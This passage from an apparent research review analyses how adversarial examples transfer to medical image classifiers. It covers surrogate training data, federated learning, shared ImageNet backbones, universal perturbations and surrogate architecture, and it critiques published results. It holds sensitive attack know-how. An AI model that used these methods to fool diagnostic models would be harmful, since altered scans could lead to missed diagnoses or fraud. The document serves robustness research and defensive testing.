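| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | d1 (the target's own) | 0.44 (100%) | 0.48 (100%) | 0.41 (100%) |
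| Same as target | d2 (other patients) | 0.56 (71%) | 0.56 (70%) | 0.67 (43%) |
| Same as target | Half of d2 | 0.75 (26%) | 0.59 (59%) | 0.65 (48%) |
| Different | d1 (the target's own) | 0.55 (100%) | 0.64 (100%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| Different | d2 (other patients) | 0.66 (65%) | 0.65 (91%) | 0.74 (81%) |
| Different | Half of d2 | 0.80 (19%) | 0.69 (55%) | 0.71 (100%) |

On the retinal photographs, with matching architectures, adversarial examples from a surrogate trained on the target's own images lower the target's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, a loss of 0.42. When the surrogate is trained on an equal number of photographs from other patients, the loss is 0.30, or 71% of the loss with the target's own images. With half as many photographs from other patients, it is 0.11, or 26%.

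On the X-rays, switching to other patients weakens the attack about as much as it does on the retinal photographs, but halving the training set weakens it much less. On the lymph node patches, switching to other patients reduces the attack's damage by more than half, and halving the set makes no further difference.

When the architectures differ, the choice of images matters much less on X-rays and lymph node patches. The different architecture already removes most of the damage, so the AUC falls by only 0.11 and 0.16 even when the surrogate trains on the target's own images. Switching to other patients changes the AUC by 0.01 and 0.03. The percentages in those cells are imprecise because they divide one small number by another, and rounding alone could put the 91% anywhere between 82% and 100%. On retinal images, however, both the switch to other patients and the smaller set still weaken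 the attack considerably.

### Different images or a weaker surrogate?

Adversarial examples made with a surrogate trained on other images might transfer less well for two reasons. The surrogate doesn't share the features that the target learned from accidental patterns in its own training images. It may also be a worse model.

The first reason fits the account of gradient alignment. Take the common and private parts of the gradient used above to explain attacks on several surrogates, and add a third part that comes from the particular training images. If their squared lengths are $c$, $p$ and $d$, then

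$$\cos_{\text{same images}} = \frac{c+d}{c+d+p}, \qquad \cos_{\text{other images}} = \frac{c}{c+d+p}$$

and switching to other images leaves a fraction $c/(c+d)$ of the alignment. If damage were proportional to alignment, the 71% on retinal photographs would mean that 29% of what the two models share comes from the particular photographs. For lymph node patches it would be 57%. AUC is not proportional to alignment, so these figures are only a rough guide.

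The lymph node sets lose the most from the switch, even though they are by far the largest. Larger training sets might be expected to reduce $d$, because models should learn much the same thing from two large samples of patients. The lymph node sets may be an exception because many patches come from the same slide, which would make 147,456 patches equivalent to far fewer independent examples.

The experiment separates the two reasons fairly well. Surrogates trained on d1 and d2 should be about equally accurate, because the two sets are about the same size and come from the same source. The difference between those surrogates should therefore come from the images. Going from d2 to half of d2 reduces the amount of data, while the surrogate still shares no images with the target. This suggests that different images explain the first drop in all three tasks, and that a weaker surrogate explains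 most of the second drop on retinal photographs.

Some indirect evidence supports the second part. When Bortsova and colleagues trained networks from random weights on only a tenth of d1, clean AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.61 on retinal photographs, from 0.75 to 0.64 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.81 on lymph node patches. Halving d2 weakened the attack a lot on retinal photographs, a little on X-rays and not at all on lymph node patches. So the tasks where a network most needs more data are also those where a smaller surrogate training set weakens the attack most. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and checking it would require the surrogates' clean AUCs, but the tables report only the targets'.

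The averages also hide a strange pattern. The supplement lists each pair separately, and these are the retinal AUCs under FGSM:

| Surrogate | Target (clean AUC) | d1 | d2 | Half of d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 (0.84) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 (0.88) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 (0.88) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 (0.84) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

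With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, training on other patients' images made little or no difference for either target network. Halving the training set then removed most of the attack's damage. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, switching patients made a large difference. Results with PGD were similar, except that halving the set hardly affected the Inception-v3 surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues write that using different data substantially reduced transfer between matching architectures for all datasets, both target architectures and both attacks, but the DenseNet-121 pair on retinal photographs is an exception.

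Chance may explain the pattern, because it depends on the surrogate and each result again seems to rest on one trained network. If the DenseNet-121 trained on half of d2 happened to turn out badly, that would account for much of the fall from 71% to 26%. When the surrogate and target share an architecture, DenseNet-121 contributes almost three-quarters of the rise in AUC from 0.56 to 0.75.

In the lymph node results, the AUCs for the Inception-v3 surrogates with d2 and with half of d2 are identical to two decimal places in all four cases (two attacks on two targets). This may be a coincidence, or someone may have entered the same surrogate's results twice. If so, only the DenseNet-121 results would support the finding that halving the set doesn't weaken the attacks. The DenseNet-121 attacks became slightly stronger with half the data, lowering the AUC by a further 0.04 to 0.06.

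A better test would add a surrogate trained on half of d1, which would share all its training images with the target but have half as many as the full surrogate. Comparing it with a surrogate trained on half of d2 would show the effect of shared images at the smaller size, and comparing it with the one trained on all of d1 would show the effect of size when every image is shared. The tester should also record each surrogate's clean AUC. Differences in accuracy may not fully explain the results, because a small training set also makes a surrogate's loss more variable. Smoother surrogates lost little from small training sets in Demontis and colleagues' experiments, so an attacker with few images might train one.

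### An attacker who holds some of the target's images

Work on federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model without pooling their images, examines partial access to the training data more closely. In each of many rounds, a central server sends the current model to the participants, each trains it further on its own images, and the server averages the results into a new shared model. A dishonest participant can behave normally throughout training and use what it has learned afterwards.

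Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, assumed that such a participant keeps its own images but cannot read the shared model, because the software encrypts or encloses it. They used everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, with 500 images for each of 100 participants. The attacker collected the images of a few participants, trained an ordinary surrogate on them, and attacked it using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Li, Gao and Wang considered only images that both models classified correctly when clean. Among those whose perturbed versions fooled the surrogate, they measured the share that also fooled the federated target.

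A ResNet-50 surrogate trained on images from 20 participants reached a transfer rate of about 90%. One trained on all 100 participants' images reached only 71.94%, so beyond some point more of the target's data made the attack worse. Li, Gao and Wang suggest that extra images help at first by making the surrogate more accurate, but that once it is accurate enough, the remaining difference is that the surrogate was trained on pooled data and the target by averaging. When they trained the surrogate by averaging too, transfer kept rising with the number of participants and reached 99%. A smaller CNN was less vulnerable, with transfer rates of about 50% using 20 participants' images and 56.59% using all of them.

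Their results support both explanations for the loss of transfer. When the surrogate was trained on images from only one or two participants, about 3% of the attacks transferred. Varying the images during training and starting from ImageNet weights raised this to 36% and 48%. The surrogate still shared the same few images with the target, so the gain must have come from training a better model on them. But images from the same distribution worked less well if they weren't among the target's training images. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, was ineffective.

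### Federated learning on medical images

Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, tested an attacker with more access. The attacker is a participant that receives the shared model's weights every round and can calculate gradients from them, so an attack on the shared model would be white-box. But the attack has to transfer to the other participants' versions of the model, which may differ because of local training and noise added to protect privacy.

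They simulated three participants by dividing public datasets into distinct parts. The tasks were detecting two kinds of brain tumour on MRI (meningioma and glioma) and detecting cancer in lymph node patches. The datasets were small (1,437, 1,426 and 2,150 images), and the network was a CNN with six convolutional layers.

An attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer, whether or not the first answer was right. Averaged over the participants, PGD with 40 steps changed 33% of answers for meningioma, 64% for glioma and 82% for lymph node patches. On the images that had already fooled the attacker's own model, the rates were 84%, 75% and 80%. The second set matters more for fraud, because an attacker who can choose which images to submit will try them on their own model first.

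In a follow-up, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker information saved from earlier rounds of training. A single-step attack using this information changed 64% of answers on the meningioma task, compared with 33% for a 40-step attack without it. The gains on the other two tasks were 7 and 9 percentage points. They conclude that such information makes attacks more transferable. Among images that had already fooled the attacker's own model, however, it raised PGD's transfer rate on glioma from 75% to 82% but lowered FGSM's rate on lymph node patches from 91% to 86%.

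Some of the gain on meningioma may come from a weak comparison. The reported budget was 0.05 and the reported step size was 0.001, so 40 steps could move a pixel at most 0.04 from its starting point, and 20 steps only 0.02. Neither study reports a noise control. The glioma models classified only 62% of clean images correctly, so some of the changed answers probably went from wrong to right.

More importantly, neither study isolates the effect of training data. All the participants keep receiving the same weights, which could produce high transfer however different their images are. To measure the effect of the images, researchers would have to compare a surrogate trained separately on one participant's images alone with surrogates trained on the others' images. Darzi and colleagues advise hospitals to use diverse data and avoid uniform preprocessing because similar data should help attackers.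 That is plausible, but their experiments varied neither the diversity of the data nor the preprocessing.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used everyday images and varied how unevenly the classes were spread among participants, as if one hospital saw mostly healthy patients and another mostly sick ones. Attack success fell as the weights of the attacker's and victim's models moved apart. The gap between the two models' losses on adversarial examples also tended to grow with the difference in class mix, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other.

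Yet with no defence in place, accuracy on transferred examples was below 1% whether the classes were spread evenly or not. Uneven data measurably weakened transfer but gave the victims no useful protection, probably because the training method starts every participant from the same shared weights each round and penalises moving far from them.

Xiong and colleagues also present a theorem that relates transfer to differences in class mix. As printed, it sums the signed differences between two sets of class proportions, which always gives zero because each set adds up to 1. Their experiments use absolute differences, which do not cancel, and are better evidence than the theorem.

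### Surrogates from another hospital

For an outsider attacking a privately trained medical model, the most relevant surrogate is one trained at a different hospital, but there is very little direct evidence on this case. Bortsova and colleagues drew d1 and d2 from the same collection, so their results cover other patients but not other institutions. Curl and colleagues ran a much larger test but did not vary the surrogate's training data. Li and colleagues, in their work on lesion attacks, list differences in training sets among the factors that weaken transfer, under the name "surrogate bias". A general review, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, also calls domain shift between surrogate and target a critical factor. Neither paper measures the effect using scans from two hospitals.

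Some transfer can occur even between models trained on unrelated kinds of image. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that perturbations learned against a chest X-ray model fooled ImageNet classifiers much more often than Gaussian noise did. This is transfer from a medical model to natural-image classifiers, the reverse of an attack on a medical model, and Gaussian noise is a weak baseline. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a change of scanner would eliminate transfer.

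The 43% to 71% that survived a change of patients may not be a ceiling for a change of hospital, because an attacker from outside may have far more images. Another hospital has different scanners, image processing, disease rates and labelling habits as well as different patients, all of which should reduce what the models share. But on retinal photographs, halving the surrogate's training set reduced transfer more than switching to other patients did. A surrogate trained on 100,000 public photographs from elsewhere might therefore work better than one trained on 10,000 from the target's hospital, though nobody seems to have tested this.

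The experiment would not be hard to run with images from two hospitals, A and B. The tester trains the target at A and then trains four surrogates: one on the target's own images, one on images of other patients at A, one on images of an equal number of patients at B, and one on all available images from B. The tester then uses each surrogate to attack the same test images from A. The second and third surrogates differ only in where their training images came from, and comparing the third with the fourth shows whether more data from B makes up for that difference. The tester also needs each surrogate's clean AUC on A's images, because a model trained at B may perform poorly on them, and its attack would then fail for that reason alone. For segmentation, the multi-centre AbdomenCT-1k scans might support a similar test if the tester can tell which centre each scan came from.

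Until someone does this, a manufacturer with private training data should report transfer results for at least two surrogates. One should be trained on the manufacturer's own training images, to represent an attacker who is an insider or has obtained leaked images. The other should be trained on the best public dataset for the same task, to represent an outsider. Testing only the second could badly understate the damage if the private images leak.

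## When surrogate and target start from the same pre-trained weights

A manufacturer can keep its training images private and still build its model on weights that anyone can download. In Bortsova and colleagues' 2020 retinal experiments, attacks made on one network initialized with ImageNet weights reduced the AUC of another such network from 0.94 to 0.00. When networks of the same design started from random weights, the same attacks reduced the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44.

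### What survives fine-tuning

Developers who start from pre-trained weights usually do so because they have few medical images. *A scoping review of transfer learning research on medical image analysis* (2020) describes their two options. They can freeze the pre-trained layers and train only a new classifier on top, or replace the classifier and let all the weights change.

The choice affects how much an attacker can calculate from public weights. Write $B$ for the pre-trained part of the network (the backbone), and $z = B(x)$ for the features it extracts from image $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is

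$$\nabla_x L = J_B(x)^\top \, \nabla_z L$$

where $J_B(x)$ holds the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. If the developer froze the backbone, the attacker can compute $J_B(x)$ exactly. Only $\nabla_z L$ is missing, which describes how the loss depends on the features. For a yes/no classifier with one linear layer, it is a multiple of that layer's weights (2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50), and the attacker can estimate those by training a similar layer on public images. Full fine-tuning changes $J_B(x)$ too, so the public weights give only an approximation.

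How good the approximation is depends on how much of the pre-trained network remains after fine-tuning. *Transfusion* (2019) pointed out that diagnosis differs considerably from classifying everyday photographs, which left open how far medical networks reuse ImageNet features. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) found that pre-training helps in most cases and that feature reuse plays an important part. Curl and colleagues attacked networks that had ImageNet weights but no fine-tuning, so their results can't show what fine-tuning preserves.

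### The pre-training experiment

Bortsova and colleagues trained four versions of each architecture on d1, two from ImageNet weights and two from random weights, so each target could be attacked using a separately trained surrogate with either initialization. The table gives the target's AUC at a perturbation budget of 0.02, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over both target architectures.

| Architecture | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
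|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
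| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

With an AUC of 0, no referral threshold is safe. A threshold low enough to catch even one diseased eye also refers every healthy eye, because the healthy eyes all score higher. Any higher threshold misses every diseased eye.

On the retinal photographs, pre-training both models on ImageNet more than doubled the loss of AUC, from 0.42 to 0.94 with matching architectures and from 0.31 to 0.70 with different ones. Sharing pre-training also mattered more than sharing an architecture, since attacks between pre-trained models with different architectures left an AUC of 0.24, compared with 0.44 between randomly initialised models with the same architecture. On the X-rays, attacks did about equal damage in these two cases.

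Pre-training has the opposite effect on lymph node patches. Attacks between randomly initialised networks of the same design reduce the AUC to 0.41, while attacks between pre-trained ones reduce it only to 0.61. In the separate results in Bortsova and colleagues' supplement, pre-trained pairs had the lower AUC in all eight combinations of attack, target and surrogate on retinal photographs and X-rays. On lymph node patches, they had the higher AUC in seven combinations and tied in one.

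The mixed pairs show that the damage in the retinal experiment depended on the combination of surrogate and target. Against a randomly initialised target of the same design, the pre-trained surrogate did less damage than the randomly initialised one (AUC 0.63 against 0.44), so its higher accuracy did not make it better for attacking every target. Pre-trained targets were not fragile in general either, since surrogates trained from random weights only lowered their AUC from 0.94 to 0.80 or 0.86. A manufacturer that tested its pre-trained retinal model only with randomly initialised surrogates would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

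On X-rays, the fragility of pre-trained targets may partly explain the transfer. Adversarial examples from randomly initialised surrogates with a different architecture reduced a pre-trained target's performance by 0.19, but a randomly initialised target's by only 0.11.

### Shared starting weights or retained features?

Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons why pre-training could bring the decision boundaries of two models closer together. Pre-trained networks of the same design start from identical weights, and fine-tuning converges quickly, so their weights may have little time to diverge. Pre-trained networks of any design may also retain features learned from ImageNet.

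Pre-training increased transfer even between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which don't have matching weights to share, so identical starting weights can't be the whole cause. The table below compares the effect of pre-training on transfer with its effect on clean performance. "Extra AUC lost" is the AUC lost to transferred adversarial examples when both models are pre-trained, minus the AUC lost when both are randomly initialised.

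| Task | Clean AUC gained from pre-training | Extra AUC lost, same architecture | Extra AUC lost, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Lymph node | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.04 |

About three-quarters of the extra retinal damage and most of the extra X-ray damage remain when the architectures differ. The extra damage also tends to be larger where pre-training raises clean AUC more. Bortsova and colleagues take this as support for the idea that networks retain pre-trained features, reasoning that a network that benefits more from pre-training keeps more of those features.

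That is plausible, but three tasks are very few for a correlation. Even if the two quantities were unrelated, ranking three tasks by each would give the same order one time in six. The tasks also differ in image size, number of labels and amount of training data. The gain in AUC is an indirect measure of what a network retains, since the network could keep ImageNet features that don't help with the medical task.

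On retinal photographs, adversarial examples transferred more easily between randomly initialised networks than between randomly initialised and pre-trained networks, in either direction. Shared starting weights can't explain this, because the randomly initialised networks started from different weights. They had apparently learned features in common that the pre-trained networks relied on less.

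In later deepfake detection experiments by Mamede and colleagues (2026), adversarial examples also transferred more often between models pre-trained on the same dataset. Half the detectors were pre-trained on ImageNet and half on a face recognition dataset. Under AutoAttack, the average success rate was 12% when surrogate and target shared a pre-training dataset and 2% or 3% when they didn't. Under the attack built to survive small image changes, it was 33% between face-recognition models, 27% between ImageNet models, and 6% or 12% between models from different groups.

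Those averages also reflect other differences between the detectors. With the other characteristics held fixed, sharing the pre-training dataset added 9.39 percentage points under AutoAttack and 21.25 under the other attack. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

A direct test of the two explanations would compare three kinds of surrogate-target pair, all with the same architecture: pairs that start from identical random weights, pairs that start from ImageNet weights from separate pre-training runs, and pairs that start from identical ImageNet weights. If adversarial examples transferred as well between models from separate pre-training runs as between models that started from identical ImageNet weights, retained features would be enough to explain the effect.

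### Targets trained on few images

Developers with few images have the most to gain from pre-training. Bortsova and colleagues simulated their situation by training targets on about a tenth of d1 (3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 lymph node patches). They trained the surrogates on all of d2, which had roughly ten times as many images and none in common with the target's training set. In each attack, the surrogate and target had the same kind of initialization.

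| Architecture | Start of both models | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| No attack | Random | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Same | ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Same | Random | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Different | ImageNet | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

For retinal photographs, private training data gave a pre-trained target very little protection. Its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture, and PGD reduced DenseNet-121's AUC from 0.87 to 0.01. On X-rays, the pre-trained target's AUC fell by only 0.11, compared with 0.47 when surrogate and target had both trained on all of d1.

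The attacks barely affected the randomly initialised targets, but the retinal one was a poor classifier to begin with. Its clean AUC was 0.61, which is not far above chance and too low for clinical use. Its AUC could still have fallen to 0, as the pre-trained model's nearly did, but a network that has learned so little from its images probably shares few features with a well-trained surrogate.

The lymph node result is better evidence that a usable model can resist these attacks. The randomly initialised target had a clean AUC of 0.81, slightly better than the pre-trained one, and lost at most 0.03. The pre-trained target lost up to 0.06, so the reversal seen with the larger training sets disappeared. Both the size of the target's training set and the overlap between the two models' images had changed. The overlap may well be the reason, because attacks transferred unusually well between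 randomly initialised lymph node models trained on the same patches, and much of that extra transfer disappeared when the patches came from different patients.

The experiment did not include mixed pairs. A pre-trained surrogate might do more damage to these randomly initialised targets than the table suggests.

### Attacking through the public backbone alone

If fine-tuned models keep much of their starting network, an attacker might not need a medical surrogate. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on everyday images. They trained 352 models on four datasets, starting from 21 public backbones pre-trained by self-supervised methods (which learn from images without human labels). They trained only new final layers in some models and all the weights in others.

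Their "backbone attack" uses PGD to increase

$$1 - \cos\left(B(x),\, B(x')\right)$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the altered one. It pushes the features of the altered image away from those of the original, without using any labels or the target's classifier. The attack has to begin from a random point within the budget, because at the clean image the two sets of features are identical and the gradient is zero.

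This attack came close to white-box success and beat nearly all the attacks that used a fine-tuned surrogate. In one comparison, Arakelyan and colleagues gave the attacker every detail of the target's training but not its weights, and the surrogate differed from the target only in batch size. On average, the public backbone alone was at least as useful to the attacker as that surrogate. Keeping the training details secret may therefore do little to protect a product if an attacker can guess which public network it started from.

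Attacks from ordinary surrogates were most effective against targets with only their final layers trained, and much less effective against fully fine-tuned targets. We would expect this from the chain rule, because full fine-tuning changes $J_B(x)$ and training only the final layers doesn't. The backbone attack remained effective against both.

The study has some weaknesses as a measure of how much a shared backbone contributes. Surrogate and target always shared one, so there was no comparison with unrelated models. The success rate also includes images that the target misclassified before any perturbation. Arakelyan and colleagues claim to outperform a strong query attack, but they allowed it only ten queries per image, and they say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

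### One perturbation for every image

FGSM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on many images, so an attacker can prepare it before the patient has had a scan. The usual method starts with a blank pattern, goes through a set of images, adds a small adversarial step for each one and keeps the total within a fixed limit.

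Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested this on seven CNNs pre-trained on ImageNet and fully fine-tuned for each of three tasks: sorting skin lesions into seven classes, sorting cross-sectional retinal scans (optical coherence tomography, or OCT) into four, and classifying chest X-rays as pneumonia or no pneumonia. They made the patterns from the medical training images. The fooling rate is the share of test images on which the model's answer changes, whether or not its original answer was right.

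| Images | Size of pattern | Fooling rate across seven CNNs | Random pattern of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4% | 88–95% | 5–17% |
| Retinal OCT | 6% | 50–73% | 0–1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 49–82% | 2–7% |

A pattern's size here is its Euclidean length as a share of the average image's length. For skin images, 4% is about 6.6 of the 255 intensity steps per value if the change is spread evenly. These were white-box attacks, since Hirano and colleagues computed each pattern on the model they then tested. The patterns also worked on new images, but these results don't show whether they would fool other models. For deepfake detection, Mamede and colleagues cite 2021 work by Neekhara and colleagues in which a single universal perturbation also fooled detectors it was not made on.

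### Everyday photographs instead of medical images

Making those patterns required medical images, which an attacker may not have. If a fine-tuned model still responds to everyday photographs much as the original ImageNet model did, the attacker could use photographs instead. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) tested this on the same three tasks with three of the CNNs. Each pattern was built from 100,000 photographs from either ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection.

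With Inception-v3, the patterns made from photographs changed about 80% of the model's predictions on skin lesion images and about 50% on chest X-rays, both at a size of 4%. On OCT scans they changed 40% to 60% at a size of 8%. Random patterns changed far fewer predictions. ImageNet and Open Images gave mostly similar results, so the attacker doesn't need the exact photographs used for pre-training. The OCT patterns were fairly strong, though, because the limit for those scans applied to each pixel separately, and 8% lets any pixel change by up to about 20 on the 0–255 scale.

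The 50% on X-rays is more serious than it sounds because the model missed nearly all the pneumonia. It classified almost every altered X-ray as normal, which was correct only for the half of the test images that showed healthy patients. Minagi and colleagues trace this to the models labelling about 80% of the photographs "pneumonia". The algorithm searches for a pattern that changes as many answers as possible, so it learned to push images away from that label.

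Targeted patterns also worked, with success rates above 90% in most cases. The exceptions depended on both the model and the class. A pattern made from ImageNet photographs caused Inception-v3 to label 97.1% of skin images as melanoma, but caused VGG16 to do so for only 10.5%, barely more than a random pattern did. The article's text names ResNet50 as the resistant model, but its table shows VGG16. The table is probably right, because *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* also reports that VGG16 was the most resistant to the melanoma attack, with a success rate of 40.4% for a smaller pattern made from medical images.

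To find out whether pre-training was responsible, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 from random weights and doubled the size of the patterns.

| Images | Pre-trained model, pattern from photographs | Random start, pattern from photographs (twice the size) | Random start, pattern from medical images (twice the size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | about 80% | 50.0% | 92.7% |
| Retinal OCT | 40–60% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
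| Chest X-rays | about 50% | 22.2% | 45.9% |

The skin result fits the idea that patterns made from photographs work because the model retains ImageNet features. Without pre-training, patterns from photographs became much weaker, even at twice the size, while those from medical images still changed over 90% of answers. On the X-rays, however, both kinds of pattern became weaker. Hirano and colleagues had changed 82% of the pre-trained Inception-v3's answers with a medical pattern half as large, so the randomly initialised model seems harder to fool with any universal pattern. On OCT scans, patterns from photographs worked as well as those from medical images, even though the model had never trained on a photograph.

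Avoiding pre-training had little effect on accuracy for OCT scans and X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on skin lesions from 87.7% to 79.2%. The skin task was also where it protected most clearly against transferred adversarial examples.

All of these attacks required the target's own gradients. They used photographs instead of medical images but still needed access to the model, so the results do not show that an outsider can attack a private model. Minagi and colleagues reply that many medical models are open source, and that an attacker might estimate the weights of others because they come from a few public networks, but they did not test whether such an estimate is possible. The obvious experiment is to compute a universal pattern on the public ImageNet network and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned medical model. The backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues is similar, but it computes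 a separate change for each image, and their targets were not medical.

### Pre-training on medical images

Minagi and colleagues suggest starting from a network trained on unlabelled medical images instead of one trained on ImageNet. Such networks already existed, including Model Genesis, which *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (2021) describes as a 2019 effort to learn features that work across medical imaging tasks.

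Whether this reduces transfer probably depends on who else has the weights. Adversarial examples transferred between the deepfake detectors pre-trained on faces at least as easily as between those pre-trained on ImageNet, although faces were much closer to the detectors' eventual task. If the same holds in medicine, attackers could start from the same public medical network as the target, and only a private network would prevent that.

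Another option is to make the pre-trained network harder to attack. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) trains a network on unlabelled tissue images and adversarial versions of them, using the fact that many patches come from the same slide and many slides from the same patient. It reports stronger protection against both white-box and black-box attacks than earlier self-supervised methods adapted from work on everyday images. It compares training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of two models sharing the resulting weights.

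Bortsova and colleagues recognized that adversarial pre-training might make each fine-tuned model more robust, but might also make the models more alike, which would help an attacker who starts from the same weights. Adding medical and adversarial pre-training to their table of matched and mixed pairs would show which effect is larger.

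## Choosing the surrogate's architecture

An attacker who doesn't know which public network a product started from also has to guess its architecture. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families and found that a wrong guess usually reduced transfer. Under iterative FGSM, transfer was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets, and between the two VGG networks, but it could be much lower between families. The exception was adversarial examples made on the VGG networks, which transferred well to every other network, whichever attack produced them.

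Those near-100% rates come from very large changes to the images. The budget was 0.3, which is 30% of the range if intensities ran from 0 to 1, though the family pattern also appeared at 0.1 and 0.2. The rates also seem to include images that the target misclassified before the attack. That would inflate the results for weak targets such as the smallest MobileNet, which classifies only 41.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

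### What networks of one family share

Networks in the same family share building blocks, and the gradient passes back through those blocks to reach the pixels. Every filter in a VGG network covers 3 × 3 values. Stacking the filters widens the receptive field (the area of the image that can affect one internal value) to 5 × 5 pixels after two layers and 7 × 7 after three. An Inception network applies filters of several sizes in parallel and concatenates their outputs. The two designs therefore combine neighbouring pixels differently, which can give the same pixel a different gradient in each.

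ResNets have skip connections, which carry a block's input $u$ around the block and add it to the result, so the output is $v = u + F(u)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_u L = \nabla_v L + J_F(u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $J_F(u)$ holds the rate at which each output of $F$ changes with each input. The first term passes back through the block unchanged. Every ResNet has this direct route, however many blocks it contains, which may help explain why ResNets of different depths are fooled by the same images. DenseNets connect each layer in a block to all the others.

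A ViT multiplies each image patch $x_p$, often 16 × 16 pixels, by the same learned matrix $E$. The result, after adding a code for the patch's position, is a list of numbers called a token, $t_p$. The gradient for the patch is

$$\nabla_{x_p} L = E^\top\, \nabla_{t_p} L$$

so the gradient in every patch is a mixture of the same patterns, the rows of $E$, and it can change abruptly at a patch border. A CNN has no such grid.

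Shared blocks make similar features more likely, but they don't guarantee aligned gradients, because two networks of the same design can still learn different weights. The VGG exception fits this account. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* suggests that all the other networks developed from VGG's plain convolutions, so a VGG gradient may contain little that is specific to any later design. Wang and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that changing how the gradient passes back through a CNN surrogate substantially improved transfer. Part of the ordinary gradient therefore seems to be specific to the surrogate's design and useless against other networks.

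### Reading a table of surrogates and targets

ViTs arrived after that 2018 comparison. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tested transfer between ViTs and two kinds of CNN, the ordinary ResNet and Big Transfer (BiT). BiT is a ResNet-type CNN that, like the ViTs, was pre-trained on a much larger version of ImageNet.

The table gives part of their results for CIFAR-10. Each figure is the share of 1,000 images that the target misclassified after the attack. Both networks had classified the clean versions of these images correctly. The perturbation budget was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 steps. Each cell shows the result of the most successful of FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack. Where surrogate and target have the same name, the surrogate is a separately trained copy. The means cover only pairs from different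 groups.

| Surrogate | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50 | BiT-101 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 | Mean, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 99.6% | 88.9% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 29% |
| ViT-L | 78.4% | 89.6% | 42.5% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 14.8% | 29% |
| BiT-50 | 10.9% | 5.7% | 100.0% | 51.4% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8% |
| BiT-101 | 20.3% | 13.7% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 13% |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 85.9% | 87.2% | 12% |
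| ResNet-164 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 12% |
| Mean, other groups | 12% | 7% | 33% | 28% | 10% | 12% | |

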